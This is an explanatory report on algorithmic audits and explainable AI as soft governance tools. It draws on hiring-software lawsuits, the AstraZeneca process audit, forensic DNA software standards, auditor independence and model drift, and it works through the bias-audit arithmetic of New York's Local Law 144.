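# Algorithmic audits and explainable AI as soft governance tools

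## What audits, explanations and soft governance are

An algorithmic audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported finding. Explainable AI is a group of methods that describe, in terms people can follow, how an AI model works or why it gave a particular output. Regulators, companies and academic researchers use both when software makes or shapes decisions about people, such as who gets an interview or a loan. Both are tools of soft governance, which influences conduct through disclosure, procedure, standards and reputation rather than by requiring or forbidding a particular design or outcome. Audits and explanations provide information about a system, but somebody has to act on that information before the system changes, and much of the dispute about these tools is over whether anybody does.

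### A system that ranks people

Eightfold AI sells software that ranks job candidates for large employers, including Microsoft and PayPal (Fortune, 2026). Job seekers sued the company in January 2026, alleging that it gathered data on more than a billion workers, scored applicants from zero to five and discarded the low scorers before a human looked at them (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Under Fire*, 2026). They also allege that the software labelled people "team player" or "introvert", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). These remain allegations, and by April 2026 the case was before a federal court in California.

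According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), the plaintiffs object that applicants had no chance to correct inaccuracies in reports hidden from them. They do not claim that the ranking was biased. Their main legal ground is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US statute on consumer reports, and they draw a comparison with credit agencies, which must tell people why their score fell.

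A rejected applicant in this position knows only that she didn't get an interview. She can't tell whether the cause was a weak application, a wrong date in the file or some trait that correlates with her age. A copy of the program wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) point out that the code is unlikely to contain a line telling the computer to discriminate by race. If a program scores people using an equation with many variables, its results are hard to predict without entering actual values, and some bad behaviour appears only when a particular program runs on particular data. They cite the discussion site Reddit, which had published part of its ranking code, yet expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did.

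Companies guard their code as a trade secret. Even full disclosure would not make clear how a neural network gets from an input to a result, because the model's behaviour depends on a very large number of learned numerical weights. Discrimination is also a pattern across many decisions, which no single applicant sees.

### Algorithmic audits

Social scientists faced the same difficulty with landlords long before they faced it with software. In the 1970s, economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed what became known as the audit study. Researchers send out two testers who are closely matched except in one respect, such as ethnicity, and record how the landlord treats each of them. One pair proves little, since the flat may have been let between the two enquiries. But if 200 pairs enquired and landlords offered a viewing to 150 of the white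 testers and 110 of the Black ones, chance and individual circumstances would not explain the gap very well. Researchers can establish this without asking landlords about their motives.

A later variant uses letters instead of actors. Researchers write job applications of equal merit, put the name Emily on some and Lakisha on others, assign them at random to employers and count the replies. This gives tighter control than sending people, because any two human testers differ in more than one way. Both versions deceive landlords and employers, who have not consented and lose some time to fictitious enquiries. Scholars have accepted this because they think the evidence matters enough.

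Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 to apply this method to internet platforms. The early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no particular landlord mattered much. Online, however, one company may handle as much as 98% of a country's searches, so an audit of search is in practice an investigation of that company, which may well resist. The proposed methods ranged from reading disclosed code to recruiting volunteers as testers, and included "sock puppets", programs that pose as users. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, later returned to housing, using sock puppets with online profiles that simulated particular demographic groups.

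Another form of auditing comes from accounting. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) describes a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity need not be software, so an auditor in this tradition may examine how a company chose its training data, who approved the release and whether anyone monitors results afterwards. The auditor must work independently of the company's day-to-day management. Publishing a code of conduct does not count as an audit, because an audit is meant to demonstrate that conduct matches the code.

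One of the two traditions is adversarial and the other is broadly cooperative, but in both an auditor compares what a system or company does with a standard. The result depends heavily on which standard is used. Common definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another, so a system can satisfy one and fail the next. A clean finding therefore means only that the auditee met the chosen standard.

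### Explainable AI

Audits look for patterns, while explainable AI tries to give the reason that a person who has been turned down usually wants. Some of its methods describe a model as a whole, for instance by approximating it with simpler rules. Others explain a single output. A feature attribution shows how much each input contributed, so an applicant's score of two out of five might be due mostly to a gap in her employment history and partly to a missing certificate. A counterfactual explanation states which changes would have produced a different decision, for example that she would have scored three with the certificate.

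She can't learn from either kind of statement whether the system treats people like her fairly. An attribution may show that race contributed nothing to her score, because race was never an input, even though her postcode acted as a proxy for it. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, warn of this gap in SHAP, a widely used tool that calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Conversely, an auditor can establish that a tool passes over older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones and still be unable to say why it passed over any one of them. This is a reason to use audits and explanations together, and auditors do use explanation tools.

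### Soft governance, and the difference between checking and fixing

Mökander and colleagues, including Floridi, classify ethics-based auditing as a "soft yet formal" mechanism. *Ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making systems* (Mökander and Axente, 2021) defines both terms. Hard governance consists of precise, legally binding obligations enforced by an authority, up to an outright ban on using AI for a given purpose. Soft governance includes guidelines and norms that are not legally binding. A mechanism is formal if an organisation officially states, communicates and enforces it, and informal if it works through shared beliefs and habits. A company's bonus criteria are soft yet formal because no statute dictates them, but employees know the criteria and are affected by them.

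An ethics-based audit is a form of soft governance because a company undergoes it voluntarily, to show that it does more than the law requires. The auditor verifies the company's claims, checks its paperwork and asks difficult questions, but management decides what to change. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that the audit "does not tell human decision-makers how to act" on what it reveals.

Under these definitions, an audit that a statute requires is hard governance, and *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, an article on the European Union's AI Act as first proposed, classifies the Act's mandatory assessments that way. The classification is right about the obligation to audit, but it does not distinguish how firmly the law binds the company from how firmly it binds the system. A legislature may require a company to commission an audit, and fine it for failing to do so,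 but still let it carry on as before after a damning report. The audit is then mandatory, but its effect on the system is soft. It seems reasonable to call such cases soft governance, although this stretches the definition.

The airline reservation system SABRE illustrates the distinction. American Airlines owned SABRE, which travel agents across the United States used to book flights on many airlines. American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the ranking to put the airline's own flights first, including some that were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that it had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, required every reservation system to give anyone who asked the criteria for ordering flights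 and the weight of each. On its own, that provision requires disclosure but leaves the ranking to the airline. Sandvig and colleagues note that earlier regulations had gone further, constraining the ranking itself by specifying which variables a system could use to sort flights.

Many later laws follow the disclosure model. New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, for example, requires employers to obtain an audit and publish a summary, but sets no standard that a tool must meet. The assessments in the European AI Act are closer to a duty to fix, since a provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. A duty to fix can also come from other laws. An employer whose published audit reveals a large gap between groups may have followed every rule about audits and still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

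### Five routes from a finding to a changed system

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes accountability as a sequence in which a forum, such as a regulator or the voters, asks for information, discusses it with the responsible party, passes judgment and imposes a sanction. He adds a last stage, the update to the AI, which he says discussions of accountability usually omit. Practical work on auditing omits it too. Ojewale and colleagues (2024) reviewed 435 audit-related tools and divided the audit process into seven stages, and Kun finds that none of them corresponds neatly to an update. He sees the update as the purpose of accountability and sanctions as a means to it.

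A finding can lead to an update in at least five ways. The developer may learn of a fault and fix it; publicity may give the developer a reason to fix the fault; a regulator or court may use the finding; a buyer or insurer may make a good result a condition of doing business; or an affected person may contest a decision. Developers revise their software all the time, so evidence for any of these has to account for the possibility that the system would have improved without the audit. That requires measuring the system before and after by the same standard, and having some idea of what happened to comparable systems that nobody audited.

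Most hopes for ethics-based auditing rest on the developer. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to monitor a system continuously so that findings feed into the next version. Kun quotes Neyland's (2016) account of a video-surveillance project whose team worked on its ethics board's questions between meetings. Good evidence that this works would be a dated finding, a change that the developer's records link to that finding, and a repeat test showing that the fault is gone. The evidence would be stronger if similar, unreported faults remained. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Mökander and Axente say that auditing can help organisations that "genuinely seek" to follow their principles. They also acknowledge that an auditee may withhold information or alter a system's behaviour during the audit, and that unequal power can block a correction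 even after an auditor has found the flaw.

Publicity can push a less willing developer to change its system. In 2010 Benjamin Edelman reported what appeared to be fixed rules in Google's search engine that put the company's own services first for some queries. Google Health, for example, came first for medical terms. Google had publicly denied using such rules, but after the practice attracted attention, it changed its algorithm and stopped listing its own services first. This suggests that publicity had an effect, but favouring one's own services also raises antitrust problems, so this case alone cannot show whether Google acted out of embarrassment or legal caution. A better test would compare companies named in an audit with similar unnamed companies over the same months. Companies can also use publicity for audit-washing, which means advertising a weak audit to make a doubtful product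 look trustworthy.

Unlike auditors, courts and regulators can compel companies to act. Audit studies have long served as evidence in housing and employment cases, and researchers keep their statistics simple partly so that judges can follow them. In the SABRE affair, travel agents and rival airlines noticed the odd rankings, and federal investigations followed that led to the 1984 rule. Litigation over hiring software is at an earlier stage. Workday, a maker of human resources software, must face claims that its product unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This lets the case continue but does not establish that the software was at fault. Showing that audits can work through courts and regulators would require an order or settlement that relies on an audit finding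 and requires a change to the system, followed by a new measurement. Damages alone would not be enough, since a company can pay them and leave the software unchanged.

Commercial pressure has worked well in some other industries. Makers of networking equipment submit their products to an industry-funded laboratory at the University of New Hampshire to confirm that they work with other manufacturers' devices. Kun argues that no statute is needed because customers will not buy a wireless hotspot that connects to only some of their machines. He doubts that either market pressure or law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. In hiring, one reason may be that the buyer often cannot see the fault and is not the one most harmed by it. Someone who buys a faulty hotspot notices at once and suffers the consequences, whereas an employer may never learn which good candidates a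 faulty ranking tool lost it, and the candidates suffer more. Insurers might restore some of the pressure by tying cover or premiums to audit results. Contracts that require a specific audit result would be evidence that commercial pressure can work here, especially if vendors had lost sales or cover because they lacked that result and had then changed their products.

The person affected by an automated decision has the strongest motive to question it and usually the least information. Mökander and Floridi list, as one benefit, that auditing can help individuals learn why a decision was reached and how to contest it. An explanation serves the same purpose more directly, and the Eightfold plaintiffs are asking for something of this kind. Suppose they win, and an applicant finds and corrects a wrong job title in her file. Her own ranking may rise, but the model does not change, and errors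 remain in the files of everyone who did not look. A count of successful appeals would therefore show that contesting helps those who do it. Showing an effect on the system would require checking whether, after enough disputes about the same error, the developer removed its cause and the error became rarer in the files of people who never complained.

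## Setting up an audit: standard, auditor, access and expiry

Decisions made before testing heavily influence what an audit can reveal, and therefore what anyone can later fix. The organisation being audited often chooses the claim to test, the standard, the auditor and the auditor's access, and decides how long the result remains valid and who may read it.

### The claim: what a system does, or how a company manages it

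Suppose the maker of a hiring tool claims that it treats older applicants fairly. An auditor can test the tool's outputs, for instance by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in age and comparing the scores. The auditor can also run a process audit, which examines the management behind the tool, including whether anyone defined fair treatment, tested for it before release and had the authority to delay the release if the test went badly. An output audit directly measures how the tool treats applicants, but it covers only the cases the auditor tried, on a version that already exists. A process audit can find a weakness before there is anything to test and may improve tools the company has yet to build, but a well-run company can still produce a biased tool.

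The drug company AstraZeneca underwent a process audit in the last quarter of 2021, which Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. They followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. The standard for the audit was a set of five ethics principles that AstraZeneca had published in November 2020, which included promises that its AI would be fair, secure and explainable. An outside professional services firm reviewed how the company governed AI as a whole and then looked more closely at selected projects. Its auditors read documents and asked managers and developers open-ended questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. They did not examine code or datasets in detail, or test any model's outputs. This surprised some of the staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has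 to do with AI?"

The audit revealed things that no output test would have found. AstraZeneca had trouble deciding which of its systems counted as AI, since some managers insisted that they were only doing statistics. It settled on a list of examples, which put an automated test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial under the rules, but not a routine statistical test during data analysis. The company had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose which projects they examined. Research staff tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff tended to think of it in terms of money and contracts. Parts of the organisation still did not know about the document setting out the principles. The prospect of the audit also prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and to set up procedures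 that would show they were following them.

None of this shows whether any AstraZeneca model was fair. Mökander and Floridi say that a process audit can verify claims about a company's quality management, but not what a system that keeps learning will do over time. They set out to describe the difficulties of conducting an audit and did not try to measure whether this one changed any system's behaviour. AstraZeneca also paid for Mökander's doctoral studies, and they acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to report what the sponsor would like. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, even without technical tests. To defend this effort, they cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix during testing as during design.

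An auditor can examine both process and results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, combine interviews at every stage of a system's life with a rubric that scores the process and its results. They tried the method on a large firm's document-tagging tool and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They acknowledge that they assume, but have not shown, that good design and governance lead to better-behaved systems. Every process audit relies on this assumption, and showing it to be true would take long studies across several fields. Until someone does those studies, a claim about how a system treats people needs evidence from its outputs.

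Whoever sets up an audit must also decide how much of the system to test. A model may score applicants evenly while the software around it rejects everyone below a threshold that the employer set badly. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 that dealt with how a system's parts work together. Nearly two thirds of those proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. The paper contrasts this with aerospace, where auditors must test at the level where a fault could occur, which may mean testing the whole aircraft. Testing a model alone is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it can miss faults that arise only in use.

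### The standard: strict enough to fail somebody

AstraZeneca chose its own principles as the standard. This had advantages, because staff had helped write them and the company had publicly committed to them. The danger is that an auditee can choose a standard that is easy to meet. According to *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, from the think tank German Marshall Fund, US regulators often settle privacy cases by requiring a company to obtain an outside assessment, which measures the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although in the same period several courts had ruled against its services in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

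A standard written by an outside body should be harder to manipulate, but its wording can still make it ineffective. Crime laboratories in the United States use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA samples that contain material from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. Before using the software in casework, a laboratory must test it on its own premises, partly to find out which kinds of sample are too difficult for it. Federal judges have excluded results in at least two cases because the sample was outside the range the laboratory had tested.

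*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these tests as audits and compares five published reports with ASB 018, a standard that an American forensic science body issued in 2020. It concludes that all five could pass as compliant. But none of the reports used the observed failures to rule out any type of sample, which is the main thing the standard's drafters wanted such tests to achieve.

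ASB 018 requires a laboratory only to "address" accuracy and to "consider" what happens when an analyst misjudges how many people contributed to a sample. It refers to meeting "predetermined specifications" but doesn't require the laboratory to write any down. Maryland's state police laboratory reported false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed as expected, although it had not stated what rate it would reject.

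The standard also lists requirements separately when they matter only in combination. In casework, an analyst estimates the number of contributors and enters it into the software. In one of New York's tests, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, which caused some of the software's errors. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. They could still comply because the standard covers accuracy and the analyst's inputs in separate clauses, and no clause covers how the inputs affect accuracy.

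Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading of each ambiguous clause, so their study shows what the wording allows, not how an accrediting body would apply it. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only the Maryland report claims to follow it. All five concern the same product, STRmix. Its makers say 91 US laboratories use it, so there may be around a hundred reports in all. But if reports from before 2020 already meet the standard, laboratories could adopt it without changing their practices and then cite it to a judge.

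Those who write standards have a reason to word them loosely. Laboratories differ in size and in the samples they handle, so a rule that fixes every test may force some of them to do pointless work. Jin and colleagues suggest letting each laboratory set its own threshold but requiring it to state that threshold before testing. A laboratory could then choose to tolerate 5% or 10% false negatives, but it could not find a rate of 16% and afterwards call it expected. Jin and colleagues also want standards to name who must do each task, since some of the reports suggest that the software's developer did part of the testing.

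### The auditor, and who pays

An organisation carries out a first-party audit on itself. Its auditors know the system, can see everything and can step in before release, but outsiders have little reason to trust their findings. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a contract with the auditee. A third-party auditor has no such contract, according to *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), and in some other industries a government appoints the auditor. Third-party auditors have the least reason to please the auditee and usually know the least about its internal workings.

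People use these labels loosely. Mökander and Floridi describe AstraZeneca's auditor as an independent third party, although AstraZeneca commissioned the work, which makes it a second-party audit under the definition above. For Kim and colleagues, a third party is anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system. It is therefore worth checking who hired the auditor in any "third-party audit".

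An auditor paid by the company it audits may hope to be hired again the next year. Without falsifying anything, it can please the company by accepting a narrow question or describing a failure in mild terms. The result can be audit-washing. The clearest hiring example the German Marshall Fund gives is HireVue, which advertised that its AI product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics then questioned the auditors' independence and how much of the product they had examined.

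Auditors can also severely criticise the company that pays them. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit under pressure from Congress and campaigners, and in July 2020 its auditors published an 89-page report that called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The audit dealt more with company policy than with algorithms. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted. The weak point was that nothing obliged the company to act on the findings, rather than any lack of independence among the auditors.

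These individual cases cannot show how much payment by the auditee usually distorts a finding. Measuring that would require auditors who are paid by the auditee and auditors who are not to examine the same systems. Groves and colleagues write that independent assessment tends to be of higher quality because it reduces conflicts of interest, but they interviewed 15 practitioners and experts and did not measure the difference. The conflict is real enough to guard against, although the size of its effect is unknown.

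One safeguard is to have someone other than the audited organisation choose or pay the auditor. Ben Wagner and co-authors, whose proposal the German Marshall Fund describes, recommend "auditing intermediaries" that are independent of both the government and the company. Most other proposals try to turn auditing into a profession. In his doctoral thesis, Mökander (2023) warns that without established practices, a claim that a system has been audited is hard to verify and may give a false sense of security. In Britain alone, more than 500 companies offer auditing services, and about 80 specialise in them. Groves and colleagues propose separate certificates for different kinds of audit, so that an auditor of lending models could prove different skills from an auditor of social media. They also propose a shared professional ethic and standards for particular uses. Their interviewees agreed that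 auditors need technical, legal and risk management expertise, but disagreed about who should certify them, and some feared that certification would do little to raise quality.

Financial auditing is the usual model, and its history gives some grounds for caution. English law first required company audits in the mid-19th century, when auditors had no common standards, prescribed training or professional status. In the United States, independent audits became routine only after the crash of 1929, when Congress required public companies to provide audited accounts. The profession was well established when the Enron scandal led Congress to create a body to oversee auditors. Certification can show that an auditor is competent, but it does not remove the auditor's interest in keeping the client. Legal liability gives financial auditors a reason to be careful, since investors and regulators can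 pursue them for missing a misstatement. If nobody has agreed what an AI audit should check, the same threat could make the auditor too cautious to be useful.

### Access to outputs, internals, documents and staff

An auditor with black-box access can only send a system inputs and see its outputs. This is enough to establish that a disparity exists, just as the housing testers could establish one without asking landlords for their reasons. But black-box testing cannot rule out failures on inputs that nobody tried, and it rarely settles the cause of a failure.

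An auditor with access to a model's internals can see its learned weights and the values it computes on the way to an output. The auditor can then calculate which small changes to an input would push the output in a given direction, and use this to search for failures systematically. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a behaviour the developer had suppressed comes back. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued for this kind of access when outside auditors of the leading models mostly worked from outputs alone. It recommended that auditors state what access they had, because finding no problems means little if the search was weak. But the weights don't show who approved a release or how an employer uses the model's scores.

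To learn how a system was developed, an auditor needs documents and interviews with staff. These can reveal where the training data came from, which faults the developer already knew about and what it decided to do about them, which also helps the auditor decide what to test. Such requests expose fewer trade secrets than a code review would, so the company may object to them less. Mökander and Floridi count this as an advantage of process audits. However, documents can be incomplete, and staff can be mistaken or play down problems. If a team reports that it tested for bias, the auditor has only the team's word for it, and needs at least black-box access to repeat the test.

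Even a cooperative auditee may be unable to grant the access an auditor needs. When AstraZeneca's auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee answered that an outside partner held the data and that he or she had tried and failed to get it. Mökander and Floridi warn that if only systems built in-house face hard questions, companies may outsource sensitive projects to avoid them. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the purchasing process, when the buyer can still insist on answers. The problem has grown as more companies build products on general-purpose models from large providers, who may be the only ones able to answer questions about them.

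An outside auditor with inside access would be both independent and well informed. Companies resist giving such access because they fear leaks, so Casper and colleagues suggested legal, technical and physical safeguards, such as having auditors work in a secure facility. This arrangement makes good sense where the stakes justify the cost. For a narrow question, such as whether a tool favours some names over others, black-box access and enough test cases will usually do.

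### How long a finding holds

New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. A fixed term is easy to enforce and budget for. It suits software that changes only when its owner changes it, but is much less suitable for a product built on someone else's language model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how well an audit of such a product holds up over time.

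In the experiment, language models from five providers acted as investors. They read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. Combining 36 names with six universities, three elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious, gave 216 founders. Each model judged each founder 25 times, for 5,400 decisions per run. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, a year later and again in October 2026, for a total of 248,400 decisions. Every model favoured graduates of elite universities in every run on the main pitch. The study takes no position on whether that preference is unfair, and uses it as an effect large and stable enough to track.

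Only one of the four models from 2025, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. It gave different results on identical prompts. The average advantage of an elite degree fell from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The advantage of French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. Together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but no single change passed the strictest test, which allows for the small number of names.

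The provider might have changed how it ran the model, or replaced it without saying so. Facchini had only black-box access and could not tell which. The records from 2025 also lack the provider's own statement of which model had answered. This part of the evidence therefore shows only a probable shift in one model, for unknown reasons.

The models' successors still favoured elite graduates, but by different amounts, so figures from an audit of the old models would no longer apply. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite graduates about 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it did invest, gave them about €30,400 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two thirds. At Mistral, a French provider, the gap in euros shrank from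 about €24,100 to €19,700, but the standardised gap more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the new model's investments varied much less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000.

Auditees may get little warning of such changes. Facchini read the policies and contracts of six firms and found that they promised between zero and six months' notice, but that no contract guaranteed this for a particular model. In the two cases where the promise could be checked against what happened, OpenAI and Mistral had promised six months and gave three. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one model to its successor under the old name, and announced this in a changelog. A company that had audited the first model would have had to read the changelog to learn that its audit no longer applied.

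Facchini proposes that a provider's notice of retirement, a redirected model name or a change in the model's technical fingerprint should each trigger a new audit, and that every response should identify the model that produced it. Auditors can also test a whole series of models and report what they have in common. A company can also run an openly available model on its own machines, so that the model doesn't change without its knowledge. Triggers suit the problem better than fixed dates, but they work only if somebody notices the change. A sensible rule would probably require a new audit after any change of model and set a maximum term for every audit, to cover changes that nobody announces.

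### Who reads the report

AstraZeneca's auditors wrote for the company's own decision-makers. When an audit is confidential like this, staff speak more freely, trade secrets stay inside the company and the findings reach people who can act on them. A thorough internal audit can also uncover problems that expose the company to a lawsuit, so a company that expects to publish everything may prefer not to look for them. Some scholars have therefore proposed legal protection for firms that audit themselves.

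Confidentiality is harder to defend once a company uses the audit to reassure other people. HireVue advertised its audit but required readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The German Marshall Fund points out that similar agreements between companies and their auditors can prevent anyone from comparing results across firms. In criminal cases the defendant has the most at stake, yet Jin and colleagues found only five genotyping reports in the public repository they searched. These reports often described the test samples as "varying" in some respect without giving the range, so a defence lawyer could not tell whether the laboratory had ever tested a sample like the one in her case.

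A short summary does not solve this, because an outsider who wants to repeat a test needs to know what the auditor fed into the system, which version was tested and what counted as a failure. Facchini could compare 2025 with 2026 only because the original prompts had survived in a file. Where full publication would reveal personal data or trade secrets, the auditor can send the complete record to a regulator or independent intermediary that has the staff to read it, and publish only the parts that aren't sensitive.

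## Auditing a hiring tool for unequal outcomes

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to enforce a law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed the law, Local Law 144, in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rules and enforces them. The audit is mostly division, so anyone can redo it by hand and see what it measures. Researchers have had time to check how many employers comply and what their published audits contain.

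### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants for jobs based at a New York office or to screen staff for promotion. An independent auditor must have audited the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) the employer need not offer one. The penalty for a violation is between $500 and $1,500 a day.

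The definition of a tool that needs an audit covers both the software and how the employer uses it. The software must use statistical or machine learning techniques to produce an output such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The employer must then rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the score more weight than anything else therefore needs an audit, while one that uses identical software but gives the score and an interview equal weight does not. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

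The employer is responsible for the audit even when a software company built the tool and holds the data, partly because a city has little authority over a company based elsewhere. The audit compares outcomes by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not by age or disability, so it could find no disparities in a tool that rejected every applicant over 50.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

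For a tool that advances or rejects applicants, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of applicants in that group who advance. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If the highest rate is 50%, the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8.

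Other tools only give scores, and each employer sets its own cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates a scoring rate for each group, which is the share of its members who scored above the median for all applicants. The impact ratio is again one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. DCWP illustrates this with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". About 54% of the men and 45% of the women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. But only 3 of the 12 Asian women do, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool.

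The figure of 0.8 comes from the older four-fifths rule. US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls this a rule of thumb. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can expect scrutiny but may be able to justify the disparity, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose a discrimination case.

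Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no passing threshold. DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds. Discrimination claims go to a separate body, the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Using the median can also miss disparities, because employers set their own thresholds and may interview far fewer than half of the applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each group scores above the median, and the employer interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores. The official impact ratio is 1.0. But if 16 of those 20 are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview, and the ratio at the employer's actual threshold is 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring disparities at every point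 in the range of scores, which would reveal a gap like this.

### A worked audit

Suppose 400 people apply for jobs with one employer and a tool selects 100 of them, as follows.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |

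The tool selected 50 of the 200 men and 50 of the 200 women, so the impact ratio by sex is 1.0. It also selected 50 of the 200 white applicants and 50 of the 200 Black applicants, so the ratio by race is 1.0 too. But white women and Black men were selected only two thirds as often as white men and Black women, a disparity that an auditor would miss by checking only sex and race separately. The high rate for Black women offsets the low rate for white women in the figures for women, and the high rate for white men offsets it in the figures for white applicants. DCWP's rule addresses this by also requiring impact ratios for groups that combine sex and race.

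The next step is to check whether the gap could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two selection rates measures how far the observed difference typically is from the true one by chance. For rates of 30% and 20% with 100 applicants in each group, it is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or about 0.061. The gap of 0.10 is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the evidence against the tool is weak. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same rates, the standard error falls to about 0.019 and the gap is about 5.2 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. The impact ratio, which measures the size of the gap, is 0.67 in both cases, so it doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

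The figure of one in ten is still too generous, because it treats the two groups as chosen in advance. Under Local Law 144, the auditor sees the results and then compares every group with whichever did best. If a tool gave all four groups the same 25% chance, luck alone would push the lowest impact ratio below 0.8 in more than three quarters of audits with 100 applicants per group, but in fewer than 3% of audits with 1,000 per group. One auditor complained to Groves, Metcalf and colleagues about this feature of the law, because the usual practice is to decide which groups to protect before seeing the data. The law requires neither a standard error nor a minimum number of applicants, so readers have to work out from the published counts whether a low ratio could be due to luck.

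### Missing people, small groups and borrowed data

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. The auditor must report the number of these applicants but exclude them from the calculation, and DCWP forbids guessing their race or sex. In DCWP's example audit, a selection tool chose 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. These figures exclude 250 people whose race or sex was unknown.

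Gerchick and colleagues suggest a way to calculate how much missing demographic data could change the result. They assume that everyone in the unknown category belongs to one group, then calculate that group's selection rate twice, first as if the tool had rejected all the unknown applicants and then as if it had selected them all. In DCWP's example, the rate for Black applicants could be as low as 27% (170 / 640) or as high as 66% (420 / 640). If the white rate stays the same, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

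Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that such extremes are unlikely. Under the milder assumption that the unknown group has the same racial make-up as everyone else, about 38 of the 250 would be Black. If the tool had rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77. The true ratio could therefore be on either side of the four-fifths line, even though the reported 0.84 is above it.

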